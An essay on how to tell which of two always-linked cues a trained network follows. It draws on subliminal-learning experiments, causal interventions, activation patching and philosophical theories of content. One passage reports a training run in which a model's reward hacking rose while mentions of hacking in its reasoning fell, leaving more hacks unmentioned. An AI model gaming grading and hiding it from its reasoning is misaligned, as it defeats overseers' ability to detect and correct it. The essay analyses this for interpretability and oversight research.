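Some traces can't be seen by reading the outputs. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through text that seems unrelated to that preference, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every response containing anything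 but numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining responses and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before this training, 8.9 per cent of the model's responses mentioned wolves. Some students then trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). When tested with the same prompt, up to 50.4 per cent of these students' responses mentioned wolves, but only 12.9 per cent did with an empty prompt. When the prompt in both training and testing identified the student as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

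Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d, and the matrix J converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative. Whatever the prompts, even lists of numbers, this step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to d, but not away from the teacher.

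Training a student network to imitate a red-following teacher's scores for red circles and blue squares need not reveal that the teacher follows colour rather than shape. Using the scoring formula from the previous section, a × colour + b × shape, suppose the student starts with a = 5 and b = 5, and the teacher has a = 13 and b = 0. The teacher scores a red circle at 13 and the student scores it at 10. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises them equally, to 6.5 each. The student is now slightly closer to the teacher overall, as the theory requires, but its weight on shape has risen even though the teacher's is zero. If the teacher had weights of 13 and −3, its scores on both training pictures would match the student's from the start, and training would not change the student.

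In the number experiments, the teachers' outputs differed from those of a model without the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, took the first number from each of 10,000 responses by a teacher and recorded how often each number occurred. They then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the other numbers in the list. In a family of small models called Pythia, the artificial lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. In another family, OLMo, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent, so other patterns in the lists probably mattered more there. Number frequencies can differ enough to distinguish a teacher that loves elephants from one that doesn't, even though a person searching the lists for animals may see no difference.

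Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. For Pythia models with 160 million weights, they found:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
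|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, though the effect in this setting was far weaker without them. Results conflict on other conditions. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites other work in which the effect occurred with add-ons of every size once the experimenter adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data.

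The method is limited as a way to discover a target, because the experimenters already knew which animal to look for. To find out what a student had picked up from the numbers, they asked it about animals, which is a new kind of input, and they needed control students for comparison. A negative result would prove little, because the strength of the signal depends on more than the strength of the preference. At early checkpoints of Pythia, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a nearly perfect preference, but it hardly passed to students.

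### Written reasoning

A language model might describe its own rule. If it writes "the figure is round, so the answer is 1", that is evidence that it uses shape rather than colour. This assumes that systems that use shape write such sentences more often than systems that use colour, and training can break that connection.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacking*, or earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the grading. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from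 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If hacks increased by the same 26 per cent as those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including 46 silent ones. Someone who counted only hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

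The two-cue example shows why such pressure is risky. Suppose designers penalise a system whenever it writes that it used colour. The system can avoid the penalty by switching to shape or by still using colour without writing about it. Either way, it gives the same answers and the same acceptable reasoning, so after the penalty even an observer who reads everything the system writes cannot tell which cue it uses. Google could detect the silent hacks because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking, but a correct answer about a red circle contains no sign of which cue produced it. The designers would need other evidence, such as measurements of the network's internal activity.

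Reasoning that designers have never penalised or rewarded is more informative, but observers still need to check its accuracy rather than assume it. The natural check is to see how often the written reasoning names the right cue in systems whose targets are already known from conflict inputs.

### When known values determine unknown ones

Values on a limited range sometimes determine a function everywhere. A polynomial of degree at most d is a function such as 3 + 2x − x², in which no power of x is higher than d. If two such polynomials agree at more than d points, they agree everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d and can equal zero at more than d points only if it is zero everywhere. An observer who knows that a function is a polynomial, and knows its exact values between −1 and 1, can therefore work out its value at 2.

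The observer cannot learn from those values that the function is a polynomial. A function that equals x² up to x = 1 and then stays at 1 matches x² between −1 and 1, but at x = 2 it equals 1 instead of 4. The conclusion also depends on exact measurement. Two polynomials of degree 10 that differ by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1 can differ by about 2,600 at x = 2.

Even the right assumption about structure doesn't separate the effects of cues that are always equal in training, as the weighted scores in the previous section showed. The same is true if the observer knows only that the score is some polynomial in colour and shape. Adding any multiple of colour − shape to the polynomial leaves all the training scores unchanged, but colour − shape equals 1 for a red square, so choosing the multiple can give the red square any score. If the cues varied independently even slightly, the training pictures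 would cover a small patch of combinations instead of a line, and exact scores across the whole patch would determine the polynomial everywhere, including at the red square.

Many image networks instead compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and exact values on one piece do not determine the slope of the next.

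## Is there a fact about which of two inseparable properties a system responds to?

A trained network is a fixed calculation that turns any picture of the right size into an output. Its output for a red square is therefore determined even if nobody ever runs it on one, just as the result of a long multiplication is determined before anyone works it out. If the output is partly random, the calculation fixes the probability of each possible output. Getting from these facts to a claim such as "it responds to colour" takes further argument.

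### What it means to depend on colour

The *interventionist* account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, defines causes by what would happen if something changed them. A network's answer depends on colour if changing the colour alone would change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that make "alone" precise. For an experimenter who repaints a red circle blue, they amount to this:

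1. The repainting by itself determines the new colour.
2. The repainting affects the answer only through the colour, if at all.
3. Nothing that led the experimenter to repaint this figure affects the answer by another route.
4. Everything else that affects the answer, such as the shape, stays as it was.

A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but nobody can start a storm by turning the dial. Colour can predict a network's answers in the same way. If the network follows shape, it gives every red figure in training a 1, but it would still give a circle a 1 if the circle were repainted. The third condition excludes badly run tests, such as one in which the experimenter sets the dial to match the air pressure. Storms would still follow low readings, and the dial would appear to cause them.

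Two equations can fit every observation equally well but imply different causes. Suppose Y always equals 2X. Then Z = X + 3Y and Z = 7X always give the same value of Z. But if someone sets X to 1 and Y to 0, the first equation gives 1 and the second gives 7. The correct description of the causes is the one that gives the right value in this case, even if the case never occurs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any natural process that changes one factor in the right way counts as an intervention, even without an experimenter. The account also allows causes that no human could manipulate.

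### When either cue is enough

Suppose a network calculates

score = 0.6 × colour + 0.6 × shape,

where red and circle count as 1 and blue and square as 0, and answers 1 if the score is above 0.5. A red circle scores 1.2. If we turn it blue, it scores 0.6 and the answer is still 1. If we make it square instead, the same thing happens. An investigator who asks whether the answer would have been different but for the colour, and then but for the shape, gets "no" both times and might conclude that the network uses neither. That cannot be right, because a blue square scores 0 and gets a different answer.

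We have to vary each cue while the other is off to reveal both causes. With the shape fixed at square, changing red to blue lowers the score from 0.6 to 0 and the answer from 1 to 0. With the colour fixed at blue, changing a circle to a square does the same. *Actual Causation* (2022) describes this solution for a neuron that fires if either of two others does. The firing of the first of those two counts as a cause because the effect would depend on it if the second had not fired.

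The following table shows what single changes do under each of the four rules that fit the training data. The network above follows the last rule. With the same weights but a threshold of 1, it would follow the third.

| Rule: answer 1 if the figure is... | Red circle turned blue | Red circle made square | Blue square turned red | Blue square made round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | changes | same | changes | same |
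| a circle | same | changes | same | changes |
| red and a circle | changes | changes | same | same |
| red or a circle | same | same | changes | changes |

The four columns involve only two new pictures, the red square and the blue circle. Testing the system on both is enough to identify the rule, as long as the investigator doesn't take "same" to mean "irrelevant".

Extra cues make the problem worse. If size is added as a third cue, with large counting as 1, and the score is 0.6 × (colour + shape + size) with a threshold of 1, the network answers 1 when at least two of the three cues are on. A large red circle still scores 1.2 after losing any one cue, and a small blue square scores only 0.6 after gaining one, so changing a single cue in either training picture doesn't change the answer. To see a single change affect the answer, the investigator has to start from a figure with one cue on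 and another off, such as a red square, and then change the size.

Researchers meet the same difficulty when they test parts of a network instead of features of a picture. A common method, activation patching, runs the network on one input and replaces some of its internal values with values saved from a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that when either of two parts is sufficient, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring either in a disrupted network reveals its role. If the network needs both parts, disrupting either one reveals its role, and restoring only one has no effect. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds a third case, in which the parts' contributions add up and both kinds of test detect them.

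The two-cue network has that third arrangement if we look at its score instead of its yes/no answer. Removing either cue from a red circle lowers the score by 0.6, so an observer who can read the score would notice a dependence that the answer does not show. This would not work if the network used the larger of the two cues instead of their sum, because the score would not change until both cues were removed.

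Redundant causes occur in trained networks as well as in philosophers' examples. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on the insides of networks usually assumes a simple "but for" test and so misses some causes. When researchers disable some components of language models, others take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the measured effect was less than a third of the disabled component's real contribution. Geneticists face a similar problem when a second gene becomes active only if the first fails. They switch off the second gene and vary the first, and also switch off the first and vary the second.

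Dependence can also vanish because two effects cancel. Suppose a network's shape detector reads 0.3 too high for red figures, and a second unit subtracts 0.3 whenever the figure is red. The answer depends on the second unit, and that unit depends on colour, but the answer does not depend on colour. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder makes him duck, and ducking saves him, but the boulder is not why he is alive, because he would have lived without it. To predict the network's answers, we need only the net effect of colour, which is zero. Someone who plans to remove the second unit also needs to know about both effects.

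### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Philosophers of biology have argued about a case with the same structure. Suppose only some animals in a population have hearts. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so the animals that pump blood are exactly those that thump. If these animals have more offspring and hearts become universal, did natural selection favour pumping or thumping?

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers with a distinction he introduced in 1984. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it do better on average, and selection *for* a trait if having it *causes* them to do better. In this population there was selection of both traits, but selection only for pumping.

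He illustrates the distinction with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Inside the toy is a series of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top. This sorts the balls by colour as reliably as by size, but only their size caused them to fall or stay. If there had been a small red ball, it would have fallen to the bottom too.

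### Can natural selection distinguish traits that always occur together?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that evolutionary theory cannot justify this distinction. He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, and it became central to their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which reviewers attacked fiercely.

Their argument starts from the way "selected for" distinguishes between descriptions of the same animals, as "believes that" does. Philosophers call such expressions *intensional*. If a breeder selects some animals, and those animals live in Africa, she has selected animals that live in Africa. But if she selects them *for* their big ears, it does not follow that she selected them for living in Africa, even if the big-eared animals are exactly the African ones.

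Fodor argues that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping only if pumping would have spread without thumping, and thumping would not have spread without pumping. He thinks only a mind with a purpose or a general law about which traits win could settle such claims about situations that never arose. For example, a grandmother who breeds flowers to sell is selecting for price, even if the flowers that sell best always have the biggest roots. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor doubts that there are such laws, because the same trait can help in one setting and harm in another. Being big helps some animals but makes it harder for others to escape.

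In a reply written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never denied that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes success. Several reviewers had read the book that way, but the reply calls that view preposterous. It also accepts that experiments can find the cause. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try the whisky without the ice and then the ice without the whisky. They argue that natural selection cannot find the cause, because it cannot run an experiment, look inside an organism or ask the designer. "All natural selection can do is recognize correlations between phenotypic traits and fitness," they write, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with fitness.

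Sober replies that this concession defeats the argument. Selection for pumping is nothing more than pumping causing animals to have more offspring, so anyone who accepts that pumping does this and thumping doesn't has already accepted that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. Biologists can do what the whisky drinker does, for example by disabling one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

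Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, makes the same point without the word "selection". In his example, the outer colour of some animals always goes with the colour of an unseen internal part. When a predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it, the outer colour contributed to the death but the inner colour did not. If this is true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then the better camouflaged animals become more common because of their outer colour. Natural selection does not also have to "see" the difference between the two colours.

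Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the theory empty. They argue that if "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", it cannot explain reproductive success, just as being a bachelor cannot explain why John is unmarried. The objection would be fair if biologists used selection for pumping to explain why pumping helps animals reproduce, but they use it to explain why hearts are common many generations later. That explanation depends on two facts, that pumping led to more offspring and that the offspring inherited hearts, and neither is true by definition.

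The dispute about laws is harder to settle. Sober points to a model that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a population has 60 males and 40 females, who mate at random and produce 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average 2 offspring and females average 3. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. This is a general statement about what would happen in any such population. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that such models show what follows from idealised assumptions without revealing causal mechanisms, and that a law covering every kind of creature in every kind of environment would be hopelessly complicated.

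They may be right that no single law covers all cases of selection, but a particular case doesn't need one. Fodor came close to accepting this. He retold Sober's toy as a filter whose round holes let only round marbles through, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes him as saying that the structure of the mechanism explains why a green round marble would also have passed. If the structure of a filter can settle what would have happened, the structure of an animal and its surroundings can too.

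Natural selection cannot distinguish the traits in the sense that, as long as pumping and thumping always occur together, it cannot make one more common than the other, and a complete record of which animals survived would not show which trait was responsible. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right about that, but their critics are right that the two traits could still have played different parts in the animals' survival.

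Finding the responsible trait can still be difficult. The standard explanation for the spread of dark-winged moths is that birds overlooked them on sooty trees. Reviewing the book in the New York Review of Books, the geneticist Richard Lewontin noted that their caterpillars also survive slightly better than those of the speckled moths, though the caterpillars are not black. Wing colour may be only part of the reason the dark moths spread.

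### What training favoured and what the network does

Comparing training to natural selection, and saying that it "selected for" detecting circles, needs care because the inseparable properties belong to different things in the two cases. Fodor makes a similar comparison between "selected for" and "reinforced". In his example from natural selection, pumping and thumping are traits of the same animals. In training, red and round are properties of the same pictures, but one network can follow colour and another shape, and each would earn a perfect score.

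Suppose the finished network follows colour. Following colour then caused its correct answers, so in Sober's sense its score was due to following colour. Had training produced a network that followed shape, the same score would have been due to following shape. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection is always between alternatives. Here, the score favoured following colour over guessing but not over following shape.

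If a person labelled the training pictures by looking only at shape, they would have labelled a red square 0. Their labelling therefore depended on shape, even though every label also matched the colour. This is a fact about the person, and a network trained on those labels may still respond to colour.

What the network responds to, by contrast, doesn't depend on its past. If an engineer copied the weights of a colour-following network into a new file, the copy would give the same answer as the original to every picture, even though no training selected the copy for anything. Conversely, two training runs with the same pictures, labels and rewards could produce a colour follower and a shape follower if the networks started with different weights. A description of what training rewarded therefore cannot replace a description of what the network does. Some theories of content make the *meaning*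 of an internal state depend on its history, but the network's answers depend only on its present structure and the input.

Fodor's argument therefore has little force against the claim that a particular trained network follows colour. The network is like the filter with round holes because its structure determines what it would do with figures it has never received. His argument is more useful as a warning against inferring what a network does from what training rewarded.

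### Which altered picture counts?

Changing one cue alone is harder in a real picture than in a two-column table, because a picture has many properties and some of them change together.

Turning a red circle into a square must also change its width or its area. A square as wide as the circle has about 27 per cent more area (a factor of 4/π), and so 27 per cent more red, while a square with the same area is about 11 per cent narrower. If the network's answer changes, it may be responding to the shape or to whichever of width and area changed. Resizing the circle can help to separate these explanations. If the answer stays the same for a circle with 27 per cent more area and for one that is 11 per cent narrower, shape becomes a much better explanation, though the network could still respond to size differently when the figure is square.

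The editing itself can also affect the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover because receiving treatment encourages them. Similarly, software that repaints a circle might leave a faint outline, and the network might respond to that instead of the colour. One possible control is to repaint a red circle in the same red and see whether the answer changes.

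A claim that a network responds to a colour also needs a contrasting colour. Suppose a network answers 1 to every figure that isn't blue. Turning a red circle blue changes the answer, but turning it green does not. It is true that the answer depends on whether the figure is red or blue, but misleading to say that the network detects red. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar warning about language models. Replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two people, but it will miss parts that respond only to the sentence being about a political leader, because both sentences are.

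Removing colour by showing a grey circle may not avoid the need to choose a contrast, because a network that has never received a grey figure may respond to the greyness itself. Replacing internal values with zeros has the same drawback, and *reward-lens* (2026) describes that method as off-distribution by construction. A red square is off-distribution too, but unfamiliarity alone cannot disqualify a test, since that would rule out every conflict input. The red square's colour and shape are each familiar, so the result is easier to attribute to how the network combines them.

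Some changes are physically impossible. For example, there may be no way to change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides by another route, since anything massive enough to move the moon would itself pull on the sea. Woodward argues that we can still make sense of the claim that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. The calculation is easier for a network, because anyone with the weights can compute its output for an image that no camera could take.

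Other changes are logically impossible, such as giving a polygon four sides but only three corners. To test a square detector, we could still erase the middle of each side of a square and leave four separate corners, or erase the corners and leave four separate lines. These pictures might help answer a different question, which is what marks the network uses, but neither is a polygon, so the two properties remain inseparable.

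Different altered pictures may give different results. A network might output 1 for a neatly drawn red square and 0 for a photograph of a red tile. Both outputs are facts about the network, and which one is relevant depends on whether it will be sorting drawings or photographs.

A network can also have a definite answer to every picture even if no short description summarises those answers well. Suppose we show one 1,000 different red squares and 1,000 different blue circles, and it answers 1 to 970 of the squares and 20 of the circles. "It follows colour" is a good summary of those answers. If it instead answered 1 to 600 of the squares and 500 of the circles, it would still have a definite answer to every picture, but neither "colour" nor "shape" would describe what it does.

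## What settles what an internal state represents?

A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at a small dark pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Its visual system is in the same state both times. That state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog is wrong about the pellet if the state means "fly", but right if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet doesn't feed it.

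The same question arises for the unit in the two-cue network whose activity might mean "red", "circle" or just "1". Suppose the designers labelled the training pictures by shape, but only the red channel is connected, so every red figure activates the unit and makes the answer 1. Philosophers call the activity the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often use "feature" for both, so it can refer to a neuron or to the curve that the neuron responds to. In our example we know everything about the vehicle, including which pictures activate the unit and how it affects the answer, so any remaining disagreement is about content.

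### Why a state cannot mean whatever causes it

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. On the simple theory, the thought represents paper as well as cats, because paper caused it, so the thought was correct. Nobody can ever be wrong, because each apparent error just widens the content, here to "cat or crumpled paper". Jerry Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem*. The problem also arises without error. A friend's talk about a childhood dog may remind you of your cat, but your thought is not about "cats or talk of dogs".

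Correlation, like causation, doesn't settle what an internal state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, and correlation gives no reason to prefer one of these. Correlation doesn't explain error either. A person wearing glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information as before.

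Under the simple theory, the unit in the two-cue network means "red". But if a stray speck in one blue square also activated the unit, its meaning would become "red, or that blue square", and we could never say that the network had made a mistake.

### What the state indicated during learning

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, P(C | R) = 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor where only visitors ring, but no longer does if squirrels start pressing the buttons. The state acquires its function during a learning period, when it comes to control behaviour because it indicates C. If it later occurs without C, it misrepresents, as when a child who learned to recognise dogs from real dogs takes a fox at dusk for a dog.

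Fodor objected that if the fox had turned up on the last day of lessons, the child would have taken it for a dog then too. So we could equally say that the child had learned "dog or fox". The teacher didn't intend that, but appealing to the teacher's intentions explains the content of one mind by the content of another. Fodor also doubted that learning has a definite end.

The doubt about when learning ends doesn't arise for networks, because training is over once the engineers stop adjusting the weights. The other objection still applies. Throughout training, P(red | active) and P(circle | active) were both 1, so the unit indicated both, and its history gives us no reason to choose between them. If a red square had turned up on the last day, the unit would have become active, which counts in favour of "red", but the designers would have marked the answer wrong, which counts in favour of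 "circle". Appealing to the designers isn't circular here, since we are not trying to explain *their* thoughts, but it only establishes what they wanted the unit to detect, which we already knew.

### Which connection depends on which

Fodor's own theory does without history. Dogs cause thoughts of dogs, and so do foxes at dusk, but foxes do so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too. If people became better at recognising foxes, dogs would still cause it. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets it out, a state means X if:

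1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single moment.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation is not a thought about food.

On this theory, the unit in our network means "red", whatever happened in training. Circles activated it in training only because they were red. If we cut the red channel, circles no longer activate it. If we paint all the circles blue, they no longer activate it, but red squares still do. A blue square under a red lamp would also activate the unit, but only because red figures do, so that can count as an error under the theory. If the unit followed the rule "red or a circle" instead, red figures and circles would each activate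 it independently, so it could mean neither "red" alone nor "circle" alone.

Critics ask why one connection would depend on another in this way. The natural answer, that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes what the theory is meant to explain. In a simple network the wiring gives a better answer, because we can see that circles activate the unit only through their colour. But critics can still object that not every cause depends on the one that is supposed to fix the content. An electrode could produce the brain state whether or not dogs could, and an engineer can likewise switch on the unit directly.

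### What the state's user needs

Ruth Millikan explained what a state represents by looking at what happens after it occurs. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey *produces* a call and others *consume* it by responding. The call represents the circumstance in which their response would help them survive.

In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. It spread because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's theory the visual state therefore means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. The state doesn't have to be reliable to mean this. Similarly, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others, the slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as diving for cover sometimes protected beavers from danger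 in the past.

This approach may make contents too specific. Eating a fly helped the frog's ancestors only if the fly was uninfected and no crow was nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski's imaginary *kimu* raise a more serious difficulty. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets them detect red, which they enjoy seeing. They then climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state means "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to get to a red flag.

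Our network is like the kimu. Its unit responds to red, which led to good scores in training only because the red figures were circles and the designers labelled circles 1. The unit's consumer is the part of the network that produces the answer, and it succeeded when the figure was a circle. On Millikan's theory, the unit therefore means "circle" and misrepresents every red square as a circle.

The two cues always appeared together in training, but this historical theory can still distinguish them by which one explained success. Here that was shape, because the labels depended on it. If a program had instead drawn each picture from the description "red circle" or "blue square" and attached a label to the whole description, neither cue alone would explain the labels, and the theory would give no reason to choose between them.

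### What the detector responds to

Selection *for* a trait, unlike selection *of* it, excludes side effects such as the thumping of a heart. But it doesn't settle whether a frog's internal state represents "food" or "small dark moving thing", because a trait often helps through a chain of effects. Karen Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. This increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it reach higher ground and richer pasture, and so improves its health. There was selection for every effect in this chain. In the frog, detecting small dark moving things and getting fed also belong to one chain, so there was selection for both.

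On Neander's theory, a state represents what its detector was selected for responding to. A frog's visual system was sensitive to small, dark, moving things, and this helped frogs to eat. It has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so it cannot have been selected for that sensitivity. The frog's state therefore means something like "small, dark and moving", and the kimu's state means "red". The unit in our network also means "red", because training strengthened a response to redness and there was no response to shape to strengthen. The theory relies on history, because selection must have favoured the response, and on counterfactuals, because sensitivity depends on how the detector *would* react to different inputs.

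A drawback of the theory is that it implies a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. It still allows for some errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. But it doesn't let us say that our network mistakes a red square for a circle, as its designers probably would. The theory also covers only perception and needs extending to other thoughts, such as thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't have caused.

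### What explains success

Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend his account for machine learning. On this account, a state gets its content from its reliable role in guiding successful behaviour, once feedback has made that behaviour stable. Content therefore depends on the history of feedback and also on counterfactuals, because a reliable role is one the state would also play in somewhat different conditions.

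Shea's account attributes content more readily than Millikan's or Neander's to things that lack the usual history. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On a purely historical theory, Swampman's states have no content, because no process selected them for anything. Shea agrees that they have none at first, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback. The same would apply to a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network.

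To apply the account to our unit, we first have to define success. Suppose it means answering 1 to circles. In each success, the network answered 1 because the figure was red, and 1 was correct because the figure was a circle. The condition that made acting on the unit successful was therefore "circle". If success instead means matching the label, that condition was "the label is 1", which would hold even if the labels were wrong. Landau and Keren ask whether it makes sense to assess content without specifying a task.

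*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general objection. Theories based on selection explain what a state represents in a system that already uses its states as representations, but they do not explain how that use begins. A network starts with random weights, and the fact that training selected some of its states does not establish when, if ever, they began to represent anything.

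| Account | What content rests on | Frog's state | Unit in the colour-following network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | History | Undecided if small dark things were always flies | Undecided |
| Fodor | Counterfactuals | Small dark moving thing | Red |
| Millikan | History | Frog food | Circle |
| Neander | Both | Small dark moving thing | Red |
| Shea | Both | Food, if success is getting fed | Circle, if success is answering 1 to circles |

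Another experiment on the network would not resolve this, because all five accounts are consistent with the unit responding to red and the labels depending on shape. They differ over which of these facts determines content. Philosophers have tried for decades to settle the frog's case, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposals is convincing.

### The object or the sensor reading?

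A network that follows colour and one that follows shape give different answers to a red square, but some differences in content could never produce different answers. Suppose a network receives pictures from a camera pointed at a table, and someone holds a photograph of a red circle in front of the lens that produces exactly the same pixels as a real red circle would. The network has to treat the two alike. When it sees the photograph, its state is wrong if it means "there is a red circle on the table" but right if it means "the camera shows a red circle".

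More training on the same camera's pictures cannot help. Suppose the designers check the table each time and find that one in a hundred of these pictures comes from a photograph. If the network must estimate the probability that a real circle is there, its best estimate is 0.99 every time. A depth sensor might expose the photograph, but we could then ask whether the state means "there is a circle on the table" or "the camera and the depth sensor together show one".

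Dretske met this problem in marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, unless the magnets represent only the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still represent correctly. Dretske suggested that a state can refer to the distant condition if the creature could always learn new ways of detecting it, because the state would then have no fixed list of sensor readings to mean instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete at death, when learning stops. Most networks stop learning when training ends, so their list is complete then.

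Theories on which a state represents its most reliable cause tend to imply that it represents the sensor reading. Suppose a passing fly casts a suitable image on the frog's retina 80 per cent of the time, and such an image produces the visual state 95 per cent of the time. The fly produces the state 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of the time, so the image is the more reliable cause. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call it "the hard problem" to solve both this problem and the disjunction problem with one theory based purely on probabilities. Asymmetric dependence has a similar problem. A filter over the camera that makes red figures look grey would stop them from activating our unit, but red pixels would still activate it. The unit's connection to pixels therefore looks more fundamental than its connection to figures.

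Neander gives the better argument that the frog's state refers to the object and not to the image. Frogs were selected for responding to images *as a means* of responding to objects, and not the other way round. Millikan can reply that images do not feed frogs, but catching a fly also depended on the image, since no frog ever caught one without light reaching its eye.

That answer works well for frogs, which needed real food. Whether it works for a network depends on where the labels came from. If the designers checked the table itself, training favoured responses to pixels because they were a way of responding to the figures. If they labelled the pictures on a screen, the training signal depended only on what the pictures showed, and there is much less reason to say that the network's state is about the table. The same ambiguity affects attempts to train a "reporter" that reveals the information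 a model holds, since describing the camera's picture can score as well as describing the room.

### Content in real networks

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. She asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The arithmetic inside the network cannot fully explain this, because the same program trained on different data might have assessed political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever argue that the content of such outputs depends on facts outside the system, and they give a central role to its causal history, which here includes the bank's training it on millions of old cases scored by human assessors. But 550 could still mean either that Lucie is a poor risk or that an assessor would have judged her to be one, which is another form of the problem of the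 object and the sensor.

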